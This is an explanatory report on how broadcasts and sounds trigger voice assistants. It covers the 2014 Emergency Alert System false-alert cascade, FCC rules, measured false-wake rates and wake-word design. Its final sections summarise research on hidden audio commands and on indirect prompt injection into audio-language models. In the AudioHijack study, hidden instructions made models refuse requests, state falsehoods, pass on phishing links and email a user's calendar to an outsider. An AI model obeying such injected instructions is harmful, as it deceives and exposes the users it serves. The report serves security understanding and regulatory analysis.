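Since 1994, the United States has had a specific rule against misusing the coded tones of the Emergency Alert System in broadcasts. The system carries public warnings over radio, television, cable and satellite. Its tones automatically activate equipment at stations and cable systems, and a recording of them can do the same.

On 24 October 2014, Bobby Bones, the host of a syndicated country music radio show, was talking about a test of the Emergency Alert System that had interrupted a World Series baseball game for cable viewers in Washington. The show then played a recording of the first nationwide test, from November 2011. The recording contained the code for a presidential message in a national emergency, according to *In the Matter of iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015), the order that closed the Federal Communications Commission's investigation.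 Equipment that receives this code interrupts whatever is on air and passes the message on.

The order lists 82 stations that carried the show, while the FCC (2015) said in its press release that "more than 70" received the false alert. Some of the equipment that picked up the alert did not detect that it was nearly three years old and relayed it to others. False alerts then spread across several states, on television as well as radio. Neither document gives the number of stations that relayed the alert or people who heard it.

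iHeartCommunications, which owned the show's distributor and 859 radio stations, reported the incident to the FCC itself. It admitted breaking the rules, agreed to a civil penalty of $1 million and accepted a three-year compliance plan. The plan required it to make its best efforts to remove alert tones from its playback systems and to set its own alert equipment to check the date of incoming messages. The settlement therefore dealt with the equipment that had believed the recording as well as the company that had played it.

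The false alert resembles a broadcast trigger because machines in many places accepted a recording as a live instruction. But alert equipment retransmits what it receives, so the message reached audiences that had never tuned in to the show. An assistant that wakes to an advertisement does not normally repeat the wake word to other homes, so the trigger usually reaches only homes where the broadcast is playing.

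### How strict the alert-tone rule is

The FCC relied partly on a general law against knowingly transmitting false distress signals and partly on section 11.45 of its rules, which specifically covers alert tones. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023), issued in a case against Fox, explains why the agency adopted the specific rule. Laws against false distress signals and broadcast hoaxes already existed in 1994, but the FCC wanted a ban that directly addressed the proper use of the tones. It worried that misuse would teach the public to ignore warnings, and that false activations could spread false information or block real alerts.

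Under section 11.45, nobody may transmit the tones, or a recording or simulation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or certain public service announcements. A simulation is a sound that an average listener could reasonably mistake for the real tones, so ordinary sirens and bells are allowed. The rule applies to companies that supply a programme and stations that air it. It makes no exception for drama, and a broadcaster can break it without intending to deceive anyone.

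The FCC applied this rule strictly to Fox. In November 2021, Fox used about three seconds of the alert signal, taken from a YouTube video, in a comic promotion for a football game. The promotion aired on 18 Fox-owned television stations and 190 affiliates, as well as on radio. The FCC did not accept comedy as an excuse and proposed a penalty of $504,000, although its notice does not describe any cascade like the one in 2014. The FCC (2024) later proposed to fine the sports network ESPN $146,976 over tones in a basketball promotion. This Week in Amateur Radio's *American Public Media Settles With FCC Over False EAS Tones* describes an $86,400 settlement over a public radio programme that aired on more than 500 stations.

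The prohibition was still in the federal regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them. In June 2026 the FCC adopted further changes to the alert system. *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* (2026) describes them as cybersecurity requirements to protect broadcasters from criminals and other threats.

### No equivalent for wake words

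No rule in force in 2026 appears to do the same for wake words. Regulators have begun to write rules for radio on smart speakers, but these concern access to stations. RadioToday's *Ofcom sets out initial rules to protect radio on smart speakers* (2025) describes proposed British duties that would require Amazon, Google and Apple's assistants to play the station a listener asks for, free of charge and without adding unauthorised advertisements. These duties are not yet in force, and the industry body Radiocentre expects them in 2027, according to RadioToday's *Smart speaker protections move closer for radio*.

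Australia is considering rules with a similar purpose. The Australian Government's *Radio prominence framework* (2026) addresses the problem that people cannot browse stations visually on a smart speaker, so they depend on the assistant to find the right one. Australia's new commercial radio code contains the country's first broadcasting provisions on AI transparency. ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026) describes these as a duty to disclose when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or news broadcast.

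Some American state bills come closer to the subject. One before the Illinois General Assembly defines a "wake word or phrase" as spoken words that trigger a smart speaker to listen. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a California bill would require companies to tell customers what activates their speakers and to get consent before sharing transcripts. The summary includes no duties for broadcasters. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting* asks advertisers to submit television advertisements at least 12 business days before release.

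### Whether wake words need a rule

The FCC's reasoning in 1994 supports a dedicated rule. A general law may cover a harmful broadcast, but a dedicated one specifies what broadcasters may not air and spares regulators from arguing over whether sound counts as "access" to a computer. Changing one advertiser's script would also be easier than muting a speaker in every household. Templeton, in *Burger King's New Ad Crosses a Technological Line*, thought the Whopper commercial probably should provoke legislation. Burger King's altered versions of the commercial suggest that a maker's technical defence may not deter a determined advertiser.

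But section 11.45 would be a poor model, because alert tones have little use outside the warning system, while wake words include names that people need to say. An equally strict rule on wake words would have made it illegal for Ken Jennings to address a *Jeopardy!* contestant as Alexa and for NPR to demonstrate the Echo in a news report. It would also let a company restrict what broadcasters say by choosing a common name for its next assistant.

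The FCC's test for simulated alert tones would not carry over to wake words either. The FCC considers whether an average listener would mistake a sound for a real alert tone. A rule on wake words would depend instead on whether a detector accepts a phrase. A detector may accept phrases that no listener would confuse with "Alexa", and may behave differently after a software update. A broadcaster therefore could not reliably tell in advance whether a line was legal.

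A narrower rule could prohibit advertisements that deliberately operate a viewer's device without permission. It would not cover news, drama or accidental mentions, and American courts generally give advertising less protection than other speech. But it would do little about the kinds of incidents reported so far. Of the ten cases in the previous section, only Toyota's and Burger King's were advertisements that openly aimed to operate other people's devices, and Toyota's was a safety campaign. In Britain, the ASA could probably reach the same result under its existing responsibility rule, since an advertiser that set out to trigger other people's speakers could not argue, as Amazon did, that it had tried to prevent this.

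The case for regulation is stronger for hidden commands, which are placed in sound so that machines respond to them but listeners don't notice them. Banning them would hardly restrict ordinary speech, because the audience isn't meant to hear them. According to Wiley Rein's analysis, the United States has no general federal ban on subliminal messages, although the FTC considers them deceptive in advertising when they could affect consumers' behaviour. The analysis also cited a 1990 decision in which a Nevada court held that subliminal messages did not have the constitutional protection given to speech. That decision concerned messages aimed at people, so it only indirectly supports a ban on messages aimed at machines.

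The firm nevertheless advised policymakers to wait until existing laws proved inadequate. Waiting is reasonable for audible triggers, which viewers notice and report quickly, but riskier for hidden commands. The ASA's investigation began with a viewer who connected an order for cat food to a line in an advertisement, and viewers could not make that connection if they had not heard the command.

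## Measurements of television speech waking assistants, and the design of wake words

Case reports leave out the devices that stayed idle. Laboratory researchers can calculate an activation rate because they know what they played, for how long and to which devices. Two teams published such experiments in 2020, using recorded television and other speech. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, so the available rates describe detectors that are at least six years old.

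### Two experiments with television speech

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of twelve Netflix series, containing just over a million words, to seven smart speakers in a cabinet. The speakers were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Amazon Echo Dots and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and the team used the subtitles to exclude cases where a character had said the wake word. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Invoke was not on sale.

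The study's headline figure, 0.95 false wakes an hour, is the highest rate for any one device on any one series. An Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" produced it during *Riverdale*, with about ten false wakes in 11 hours. Across all twelve series, the American Invoke had the most false wakes, with 54 in 134 hours, or one every two and a half hours. That rate overstates what a single viewing would produce, because the total includes false wakes that occurred in only one of the two rounds. According to the team's project page, the published findings supersede preliminary ones it had put online earlier, because the analysis had improved.

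The median length of these activations was four seconds or less, judging by how long the light stayed on, but one in ten of the HomePod's lasted ten seconds or more. That is long enough to capture part of a conversation, or a command that follows the misheard word.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested eleven smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 24-hour samples of television series, American newscasts and recordings of people reading aloud, each twice, and detected activations with light sensors attached to the devices. Two reviewers then discarded any activation caused by the wake word or a closely related word such as "Alexander". The table gives the results for the English-language wake words over 288 hours of material. It excludes another day of dinner-party recordings,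 which contained much less speech.

| Wake word | False wakes | Hours of material per false wake | Times the wake word was really spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 197 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Alexa | 99 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Computer | 77 | 3.7 | 40 |
| Amazon | 57 | 5.1 | 65 |
| Echo | 43 | 6.7 | 9 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 18 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 36 | 2 |

The two studies agree that Cortana woke most often but disagree sharply about Apple. The HomePod had 51 false wakes in Dubois's 134 hours, nearly as many as the Invoke, and only eight in Schönherr's 288. The teams used different programmes, rooms and probably software versions. Schönherr and colleagues also counted a false wake only if they could reproduce it. This would exclude many of the HomePod's, which were less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's in their tests. A ranking of wake words from either study therefore needs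 caution, although both found that false wakes typically came hours apart.

Many of the phrases that wake voice assistants by mistake sound like the wake word. In Schönherr's tests, "a lesson" woke Alexa, "commuter" woke a device set to "Computer", "OK, cool" woke Google's speaker and "a city" woke Siri. Dubois and colleagues found that "pickle" and "head coach" were mistaken for "Echo", and "quartet" for "Cortana". Other triggers sound little like the wake word. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports that an Echo Dot reacted reliably to 89 words, of which 52 differed from "Alexa" by three or more steps in a simplified phonetic spelling. Sounds other than speech rarely woke the devices. A car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa, but about six hours of varied environmental noise woke nothing.

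Unclear speech seems to make false wakes more likely. *Narcos* caused the most false wakes relative to its amount of dialogue in Dubois's tests, many of them during Spanish lines. The team also noticed singing, heavy accents and quiet voices among the triggers.

### Whether the same sound wakes a device again

A broadcast plays one recording in many homes, so it matters whether a recording that wakes a device once will do so again. Dubois and colleagues replayed each passage that had caused a false wake ten more times, or twice for the Invoke because of a service outage. Most false wakes occurred in fewer than a quarter of all playings, but 20.7 per cent of the Google Home Mini's and 17.7 per cent of the HomePod's occurred in more than three quarters.

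Schönherr and colleagues also replayed each clip ten times and found higher repeatability, with about 75 per cent of the triggers for Amazon's and Google's speakers working at least four times. Part of the difference comes from the counting rule, because they excluded clips that never worked again, whereas Dubois's study counted these as false wakes with low repeatability. The soundproof chamber would also have made repeated playings more alike.

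An assistant can respond differently to the same recording each time it is played, because the short frames that the detector analyses start at slightly different points in the recording. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone also add small variations. These differences can decide whether the assistant wakes if a clip scores close to the threshold, but a clip that scores well above it should wake the assistant nearly every time.

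The detector may also change between playings. Dubois and colleagues ran their main American tests in November 2019 and most of the replays in February 2020. Some clips that had reliably woken the Echo Dots in November rarely did so in February, while the decline was smaller for other makers' speakers. Some decline was likely because the team had picked clips that had worked before. But the difference between makers suggests that Amazon had altered its detector or that the devices had adapted to what they picked up.

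Whether a phrase wakes an assistant depends on the recording as well as the words. Dubois and colleagues often could not reproduce a false wake by reading the subtitles aloud. Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, tested this with phrases that had woken Amazon's speakers when Schönherr's team played them in synthetic voices. Seventy-six people recorded the phrases at home, and Siegert played the 5,251 samples to an Echo Dot. Only 150, just under 3 per cent, woke it.

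Siegert found no clear link between whether a sample woke the assistant and its recording quality, speaking speed or the speaker's age or sex. The samples that worked tended to have more varied intonation. The recordings came mostly from non-native speakers using laptop microphones, so the 3 per cent may not apply to American households. If a thousand people say "commuter" at home, each says it differently, and few may wake a device. A television advertisement plays one actor's recording of the word in every home, so if that recording happens to score well with the wake-word detector, it is more likely to wake devices in all of them.

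### Whether different devices wake together

Dubois and colleagues never saw two devices wake at the same moment. This is weak evidence about a fleet, because each device had a different wake word, and the team had expected simultaneous activations to be rare for that reason. Schönherr's four Echo Dots also had four different wake words. Neither study played the same programme to several identical speakers with the same wake word, which would have directly tested for correlated failure (failures that tend to happen together because they share a cause).

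The closest substitute is Dubois's comparison between countries. The same episodes rarely woke devices in both the American and the British laboratory. Most of the Amazon configurations had no false wakes in common, and the Google Home Mini had the most, with five. Dubois points out that low repeatability would produce a small overlap anyway, but it can't be the whole explanation. About nine of the HomePod's 51 American false wakes (17.7 per cent) recurred in more than three quarters of playings. Nearly all of those nine should have appeared in Britain if conditions there had been equivalent, but at most five did.

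Something about the location therefore affected the results. The two cabinets and rooms differed, and the British smart speakers may have run a detector trained on British accents. Schönherr and colleagues found separate wake-word models for American and British English on an Echo they took apart. Either explanation limits a trigger's reach. A trigger that depends on the model might work widely but only within one country, while one that depends on the room would fail in many homes on the same street.

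A clip that rarely wakes any given speaker can still wake many speakers at once. The advertisement in the earlier illustration woke only one speaker in a hundred, but that produced 10,000 activations within seconds. In a laboratory, such a clip could fail 99 times out of 100 and look unreliable. Randomness affects which homes respond, but they respond together because the broadcast determines the timing. Nobody has published a measurement of the share of speakers that such a clip wakes across ordinary homes, and the overlap between the two countries suggests that a figure from one cabinet may be a poor guide to it.

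The experiments also excluded the case behind most of the news reports, in which someone on air says the actual wake word. Dubois and colleagues give limited data on it. The subtitles contained "computer" 60 times, and only 12 of these woke a device set to that word. "Amazon" worked three times out of four, and "Echo" failed all four times. The researchers suspect that manufacturers try to make devices ignore a wake word in the middle of ordinary talk. An actor mumbling the word would have the same effect, but neither would do much to stop an advertisement from waking a device if someone in it speaks clearly to the assistant.

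### What makes a good wake word

A programme can wake an assistant because the detector mistakes something else for the wake word or because someone really says it. The table shows that these are separate problems. "Amazon" had fewer false wakes than "Alexa", but it was said 62 times in 96 hours of news, 49 times for the company and 13 for the fires in the Amazon rainforest. "Computer" came up repeatedly in an article about IBM. Nobody said "OK Google" in the 288 hours. A company name or an everyday noun is therefore a poor wake word for a household that keeps the news on, however accurate the detector is.

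Personal names do better on this count unless a programme features someone with that name, as *Jeopardy!* did. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon wanted a word that people do not ordinarily use, and liked the soft vowels and the "x" in "Alexa". It also offered "Computer" as a wake word, after the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. Apple added "Hey" to "Siri" to make the phrase sound natural.

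Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, since saying an extra "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. "OK Google" and "Hey Siri" had the fewest false wakes in their tests, but they come from different companies with different detectors, so the phrases may not fully explain the result. The team's other evidence comes from a smart speaker that accepts both "Cortana" and "Hey Cortana". It mistook 45 of 50,000 dictionary words for "Cortana" and 38 for "Hey Cortana", a small difference. When the team played short phrases from real dinner conversations, "Hey Cortana" did slightly worse, with 20 triggers against 18.

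How much a wake word differs from what people commonly say seems to matter more than its length. "Echo" is the shortest of Amazon's four wake words, yet it had the fewest false wakes. Adding a second word usually makes a wake word more distinctive, but a well-chosen single word can be distinctive too.

How closely ordinary speech resembles a wake word depends on the language. In Mandarin, smart speakers set to "Echo" often mistook *dàgē* ("big brother") for the wake word. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") resembles "Amazon" and turns up regularly in weather forecasts, so it could trigger speakers several times a week. "Computer" had nine false wakes during episodes of *Modern Family* in English, but only one during the German version of the same episodes.

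A manufacturer can estimate some of the risk of false activations before choosing a wake word. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) describes how to calculate how easily a proposed wake word would be confused with the rest of the vocabulary, taking into account how likely each word is to occur. Its ranking of five hypothetical wake words changed somewhat with the weight given to word frequency, and according to the paper, a real detector's performance depends heavily on its design and training. The calculation could still have flagged "am Sonntag" as a possible confusion before the speakers went on sale in Germany.

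### Sensitivity, second checks and words chosen by the user

Once a maker has chosen the word, the remaining errors depend largely on the detector and its threshold. Recent laboratory work still shows a trade-off between false alarms and missed attempts. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) turned a general speech recogniser into a wake-word detector without further training. On a standard test with the phrase "Hey Snips", the full model produced 0.47 false alarms an hour and missed 4.51 per cent of genuine attempts, while a compressed version produced 0.26 an hour and missed 6.72 per cent. The test used recorded sentences instead of television, and neither model runs a commercial assistant, so the figures do not show whether products have improved since 2020.

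Dubois and colleagues recommend letting users adjust wake-word sensitivity, as Google now does. A broadcast line that barely passes the threshold in one home will then fail in a home with a stricter setting. The threshold can also change automatically. The Echo that Schönherr's team examined lowered its threshold by about a quarter while playing music or in a call. Such differences reduce the share of devices that wake to a borderline sound, but have little effect on how many wake to a clear "Alexa".

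Letting people choose their own wake words would divide a fleet into smaller groups. Kim's method needs only 40 sample recordings of a new word, which suggests that technical difficulty is no longer a great obstacle. However, people may pick words that resemble common speech, and they would have no false-wake figures to check their choices against. If most owners kept the default word, the fleet would remain nearly as uniform as before.

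A second check can reject false alarms without making the first detector less sensitive. In a two-stage system that Amazon reported in 2018, better background modelling reduced missed wakes by a relative 16 per cent. The second-stage classifier mainly reduced false alarms, which fell by about 67 per cent with it. Amazon gave no absolute rates for either error.

Schönherr and colleagues estimated, from how long the lights stayed on, that for most wake words the check on the maker's servers accepted about half of the false wakes that reached it. Microsoft's check accepted only 8 of the 197 from Cortana, whose speaker woke most often. Two stages give the most protection when they make different mistakes. If a maker trains both on similar recordings, a sound that the first wrongly accepts is more likely than average to get past the second. Even a rejected false wake adds to the servers' load,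 because the speaker sends them a second or two of audio.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper by Samsung researchers, still calls false wakes a persistent problem, and its opening example is a television line that resembles the wake word. The researchers added a check after transcription. Their system records the circumstances in which users cancelled or ignored a response, and is more likely to judge speech unintentional when similar circumstances recur. They tested it on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant. Of these, 1,309 were unintentional, but that proportion reflects how they assembled the collection and isn't a rate of false wakes.

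At one setting, the system stopped 41 per cent of unintentional activations with this memory, up from 25 per cent without it, and wrongly blocked 6.5 per cent of genuine but noisy requests, down from 10.9 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the test included interactions from which the system had learned. At a looser setting, the system stopped fewer unintentional activations with the memory than without it (43 per cent against 55), but it also blocked far fewer genuine requests. With the memory, more than half of the unintentional activations got through at both settings. Because the system learns from a user's reaction, it could help only from an advertisement's second airing onward.

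### Listening without a repeated wake word

All of these measures rely on the user saying a wake word before each request. Follow-up modes drop that requirement for a few seconds, and Live AI on Meta's glasses drops it for a whole session. A cook with both hands in a bowl can then just ask "how much of this?", but the assistant must decide whether each new sentence is meant for it.

*Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Attention Labs' evaluation of its own software, measured how often a device with no wake word responded to speech not meant for it. The rate was 2.1 per cent normally and 7.8 per cent with a television on. A stricter threshold reduced the rate with the television on to 3.4 per cent but made the system miss more genuine requests.

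These percentages apply to every stretch of speech in the room. In the company's illustration, a home produces 100 stretches of speech an hour, of which 92 are not meant for the device. At 7.8 per cent, the device would respond wrongly about seven times an hour, and at 3.4 per cent, about three times. Even Cortana's wake word allowed less than one false wake an hour in Schönherr's tests. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how many false responses a wake word prevents, because the company chose difficult conversations for its test and a home with the television on may contain much more speech.

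In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, a study from Apple, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) found that taking the user's previous request into account cut false alarms on follow-up speech by 20 to 40 per cent. For this comparison, they held the share of genuine follow-up requests that were missed at 10 per cent.

Attention Labs' system caught 83 per cent of genuine requests from sound alone and 93 per cent when a camera also showed people's posture and where they were looking. Glasses cannot use quite the same evidence, because their camera faces away from the wearer. The camera might show that a television is in view, but UploadVR does not mention a check for this in its description of Live AI.

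These modes change which broadcasts can trigger assistants. A device already in a conversation can respond to a programme that contains no wake word or anything like one. An ordinary question in a drama could be enough, and it could trigger assistants from several makers at once, including those whose owners chose an unusual wake word. Only devices already in a conversation are exposed, and these should be a small part of a fleet at any moment, unless a broadcast first opens the sessions itself, as happened at Meta's conference.

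## Laboratory tests of commands hidden in music and other sound

In every broadcast case described so far, people could hear the words that triggered the assistants. Researchers have also tested hidden commands, which listeners are not meant to notice. Many of these tests succeeded, some in every trial. But success often meant only that a program on the researchers' own computer produced the intended transcript, a much weaker result than a kitchen speaker acting on a television advertisement.

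### How a machine and a listener can disagree

A speech recogniser discards much of the detail in a recording and chooses the words that best fit what remains. People rely on other cues, including what they expect to hear, and pay little attention to a faint hiss beneath a song. Two recordings can therefore sound the same to a person but produce different transcripts, and a recogniser can transcribe a noise that nobody can make out as a clear sentence. A similar mismatch between human hearing and speech recognition caused television lines to wake assistants by mistake. Researchers call a recording designed to produce such a mismatch an adversarial example.

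A listener may miss a command because it is too high-pitched to hear, sounds like meaningless noise, or is part of a song that seems normal. Noise hides a command least well, since a harsh burst may make someone look at the speaker even if they cannot make out a word.

The results also depend on how much the researchers knew about the recogniser they were testing. In a white-box test they have full access to its internal workings, while in a black-box test they can only play sounds to it and see what it does, like most people who buy a smart speaker.

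### Garbled speech and altered files

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues ran a black-box test of Google's speech recognition on two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6. They played normal and garbled versions of three phrases from loudspeakers about three metres away in a conference room, while ceiling loudspeakers played background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. People recruited online then tried to transcribe the recordings.

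| Phrase | Phones, normal version | Phones, garbled version | People, normal version | People, garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Overall, the phones recognised 60 per cent of the garbled phrases and 85 per cent of the normal ones. They recognised the garbled wake word about as often as the real one, within the uncertainty of only 40 trials for each. An attacker would also need the command after the wake word to work. If the two succeeded independently, the garbled wake word and airplane-mode command would both have worked about 43 per cent of the time. The garbled "Call 911" was hardly hidden, because nearly everyone understood it.

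The listeners knew that the speech might be distorted, could replay it and earned a bonus for each correct answer. People at home would hear it once, without warning, so fewer of them would probably understand the words. The test did not measure how many people would notice a strange noise. The commands were loud, at about 88 decibels beside the phones, and the phones did not recognise them from more than 3.5 metres away. A television across a small living room is within that range, but few people watch it at that volume.

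Two members of the team, Carlini and Wagner, then tried to make altered audio sound normal to listeners. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), they slightly changed ordinary recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser from Mozilla, would transcribe them as phrases they chose. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten phrases that differed from the original, and DeepSpeech transcribed every one exactly. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compared to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and someone talking. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and return an empty transcript for speech.

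Carlini and Wagner ran a white-box test and gave DeepSpeech the files directly. The recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and a little random noise made the basic versions fail. They therefore called the real-world threat limited, though they expected later researchers to overcome the problem. They measured how quiet the changes were, but acknowledged that their measure might not perfectly match what people notice, and invited readers to listen to samples.

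### What CommanderSong's 96 per cent measured

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs and tested them on Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser popular with researchers. They reported that Kaldi transcribed all twelve commands perfectly when it received the song files directly. For the over-the-air test, they played songs containing two of the commands through three kinds of loudspeaker in a meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 6S from 1.5 metres away, and gave the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate ranged from 60 to 96 per cent.

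The paper's introduction gives the over-the-air success rate as 96 per cent, but that was the best of six results. It is also the share of words Kaldi transcribed correctly, not the share of attempts in which it got the whole command right. The command was to call a nine-digit number, so one wrong digit would be enough to call a stranger. It contained twelve words, and one wrong word in a single playing would lower the score to 92 per cent. The 96 per cent must therefore be an average over several playings, with about one wrong word for every two playings. Kaldi could have transcribed the whole command correctly in as few as 52 per cent of the playings or as many as 96 per cent. With a laptop's loudspeaker the same command scored 60 per cent, and at that rate Kaldi may never have got all of it right.

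Yuan and colleagues reported no tests on Google Assistant, Alexa, Siri or Cortana, although their commands began with "Okay Google" or "Echo". The Kaldi software transcribed these wake words like any other words, and there was no separate wake-word detector to get past. The team knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so they built a stand-in from the software and an iPhone's recorder.

None of the 204 people in a listening survey recognised any part of a command hidden in the songs. But about 65 per cent heard something abnormal in the versions meant for loudspeakers, compared with 15 to 28 per cent, depending on the type of music, for the versions given to Kaldi as files. The loudspeaker versions needed much larger changes to the song for the command to work when played over the air. Most of those who heard noise and gave a source for it blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded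 like a radio, and only about 2 per cent of all listeners blamed the song itself. This might suit an attacker, because people who blame a poor loudspeaker have no reason to suspect a command.

The team also tried recordings made for Kaldi on software from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech-recognition company. iFLYTEK's voice-typing app for phones recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time but never recognised "airplane mode on". DeepSpeech recognised none of the samples the team gave it.

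In the test closest to a broadcast, Yuan and colleagues simulated a radio station and played the altered song through an ordinary radio near three phone models running the iFLYTEK program. The words "open the door" appeared on the screen each time. This shows that a hidden command can survive radio transmission, but the only effect was text on a phone. They wrote that such songs could affect millions of users through YouTube and radio. They based that figure on audience size and did not measure how many devices in different homes would respond.

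*Devil's Whisper*, a 2020 paper by several members of the CommanderSong team, tested physical attacks on commercial speech-recognition devices. Chen and colleagues, whose study comes next, cite it in their review of earlier work. The 2018 tests did not include Alexa or Google Assistant, so the 96 per cent figure does not cover them, but their absence is not evidence that they would have resisted.

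### Audio that a user gives to a model

Newer research has moved from speech recognisers to audio-language models, which can act on sound as well as transcribe it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker hides an instruction in a recording but cannot see or change what a user will ask the model to do with it. When the user gives the model the recording and asks for something ordinary, such as a meeting transcript or the name of a song, the model follows the hidden instruction as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

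The team tried to make 13 models misbehave in six ways: say that they could not hear the audio, refuse the request, state something false, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona such as a pirate, or misuse a tool. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 per cent on requests that the team had not used when preparing the audio. Three other language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour, except in the tool tests, where success required a working tool call.

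In those tests, models searched the web, downloaded a file, or looked up the user's calendar and emailed the entries to an outsider. Mistral's Voxtral-Mini emailed the calendar entries only 59 per cent of the time, largely because it often asked the user to confirm before sending. This confirmation step gave some protection even though nobody had designed it for this attack. Amazon relies on the same kind of step for voice purchases.

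Chen and colleagues then tried the audio on three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. For each misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had worked on a model running on their own computers. The table gives the share that also worked on the commercial agents.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
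| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures show how well a success on one system carries over to another. They don't give the chance that a new recording would succeed, because the team had already discarded the failures. Success carried over fairly well to the first two agents, for which the team had models closely related to the commercial one. The rates were lower for every misbehaviour on Voxtral Small, which shares its sound-processing component with Voxtral Mini but has a different language model. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between models remains insufficient, especially between different families. If a company publishes a model and sells a service based on it, attackers can therefore practise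 on the published model, but the results provide little evidence about assistants whose makers keep their models private.

The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker than the evidence for the success rates. Chen and colleagues used computed measures of sound quality and report in their ethics statement that no human subjects took part. For their own method, they also compared the altered audio with a processed copy of the original recording instead of the untouched one. The scores may be a good guide to what people notice, but most listeners in the CommanderSong survey heard something wrong, so a listening test would be useful.

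The test conditions were far easier than those for a television waking a speaker across a room. In AudioHijack, the user has already started a session and deliberately given the model the recording, so the recording doesn't need to imitate a wake word and reaches the model unaltered. Sound from a television must first trigger a wake-word detector, and it reaches the microphone mixed with echoes and other noise in the room. The assistant must then treat it as a request, even though nobody has asked it to listen to the television.

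One altered recording could still reach many people. If an attacker hid an instruction in a popular podcast, everyone who asked a vulnerable model to summarise the episode could trigger it. They would do so at different times over days or weeks, whereas an advertisement reaches every home in the same few seconds. Each user could suffer as much harm, but the maker's servers would not face a sudden load. More assistants could be triggered at once if people left them in open sessions while a programme played, as Live AI on Meta's glasses allows.

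Chen and colleagues ran the open models on their own computers and reached the commercial ones through the vendors' programming interfaces. Neither route needs a loudspeaker, and the researchers say they did not examine integrated platforms or devices. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team also injected audio into a live voice chat, but not whether that sound passed through the air. AudioHijack's published success rates therefore can't be treated as over-the-air results.

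The team told Microsoft and Mistral about the weaknesses and sent them working examples. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said the company appreciated work "to advance understanding of this type of technique". The quote does not show that Microsoft changed its agent. Mistral appears not to have replied publicly.

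### Audio-language models and loudspeakers

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) did send sound through the air to an audio-language model in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They played noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose internal workings they knew. They wanted the model to output a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen". Of the five ways they prepared the noise, three never worked, one worked 70 per cent of the time and one worked every time.

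The perfect score came from ten runs of the model, and a run counted as a success if the output merely contained the phrase. Qwen2-Audio was not controlling a phone or speaker. The researchers call this a basic scenario, without a real wake-word detector or the password checks that might protect a money transfer. When they slightly changed the sampling rate of the iPhone's recording, success fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the same change made no difference with the original file. They warn that an attacker who expected such processing could prepare for it.

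The tests in *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) come closer to the conditions of a room in use. In some, a loudspeaker played ordinary speech with an injected command over it, and a device's microphone recorded the mixture for an AI agent. Some attacks worked at every distance tested, although distance generally weakened them. A few combinations of model and attack still succeeded about half the time when the sound came from the side. The tests also included foreign-language commands, played from two to five metres away, that a household would hear but might not understand. Such a command could pass as dialogue in a subtitled film, so it may need less disguise than one hidden as noise in a song.

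Making a speech recogniser fail is a more modest goal than making it obey commands. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a loudspeaker test in which altered speech raised the share of wrong words in the transcript from 7 to 78 per cent. The researchers played the audio at a fixed volume to smartphones facing the loudspeaker, and left other rooms, distances and background noise to future work. Sadasivan and colleagues found that specially designed background noise also made Qwen2-Audio misunderstand speech. A broadcast of this kind could leave many people unable to use their assistants while it played, though it would not operate their devices.

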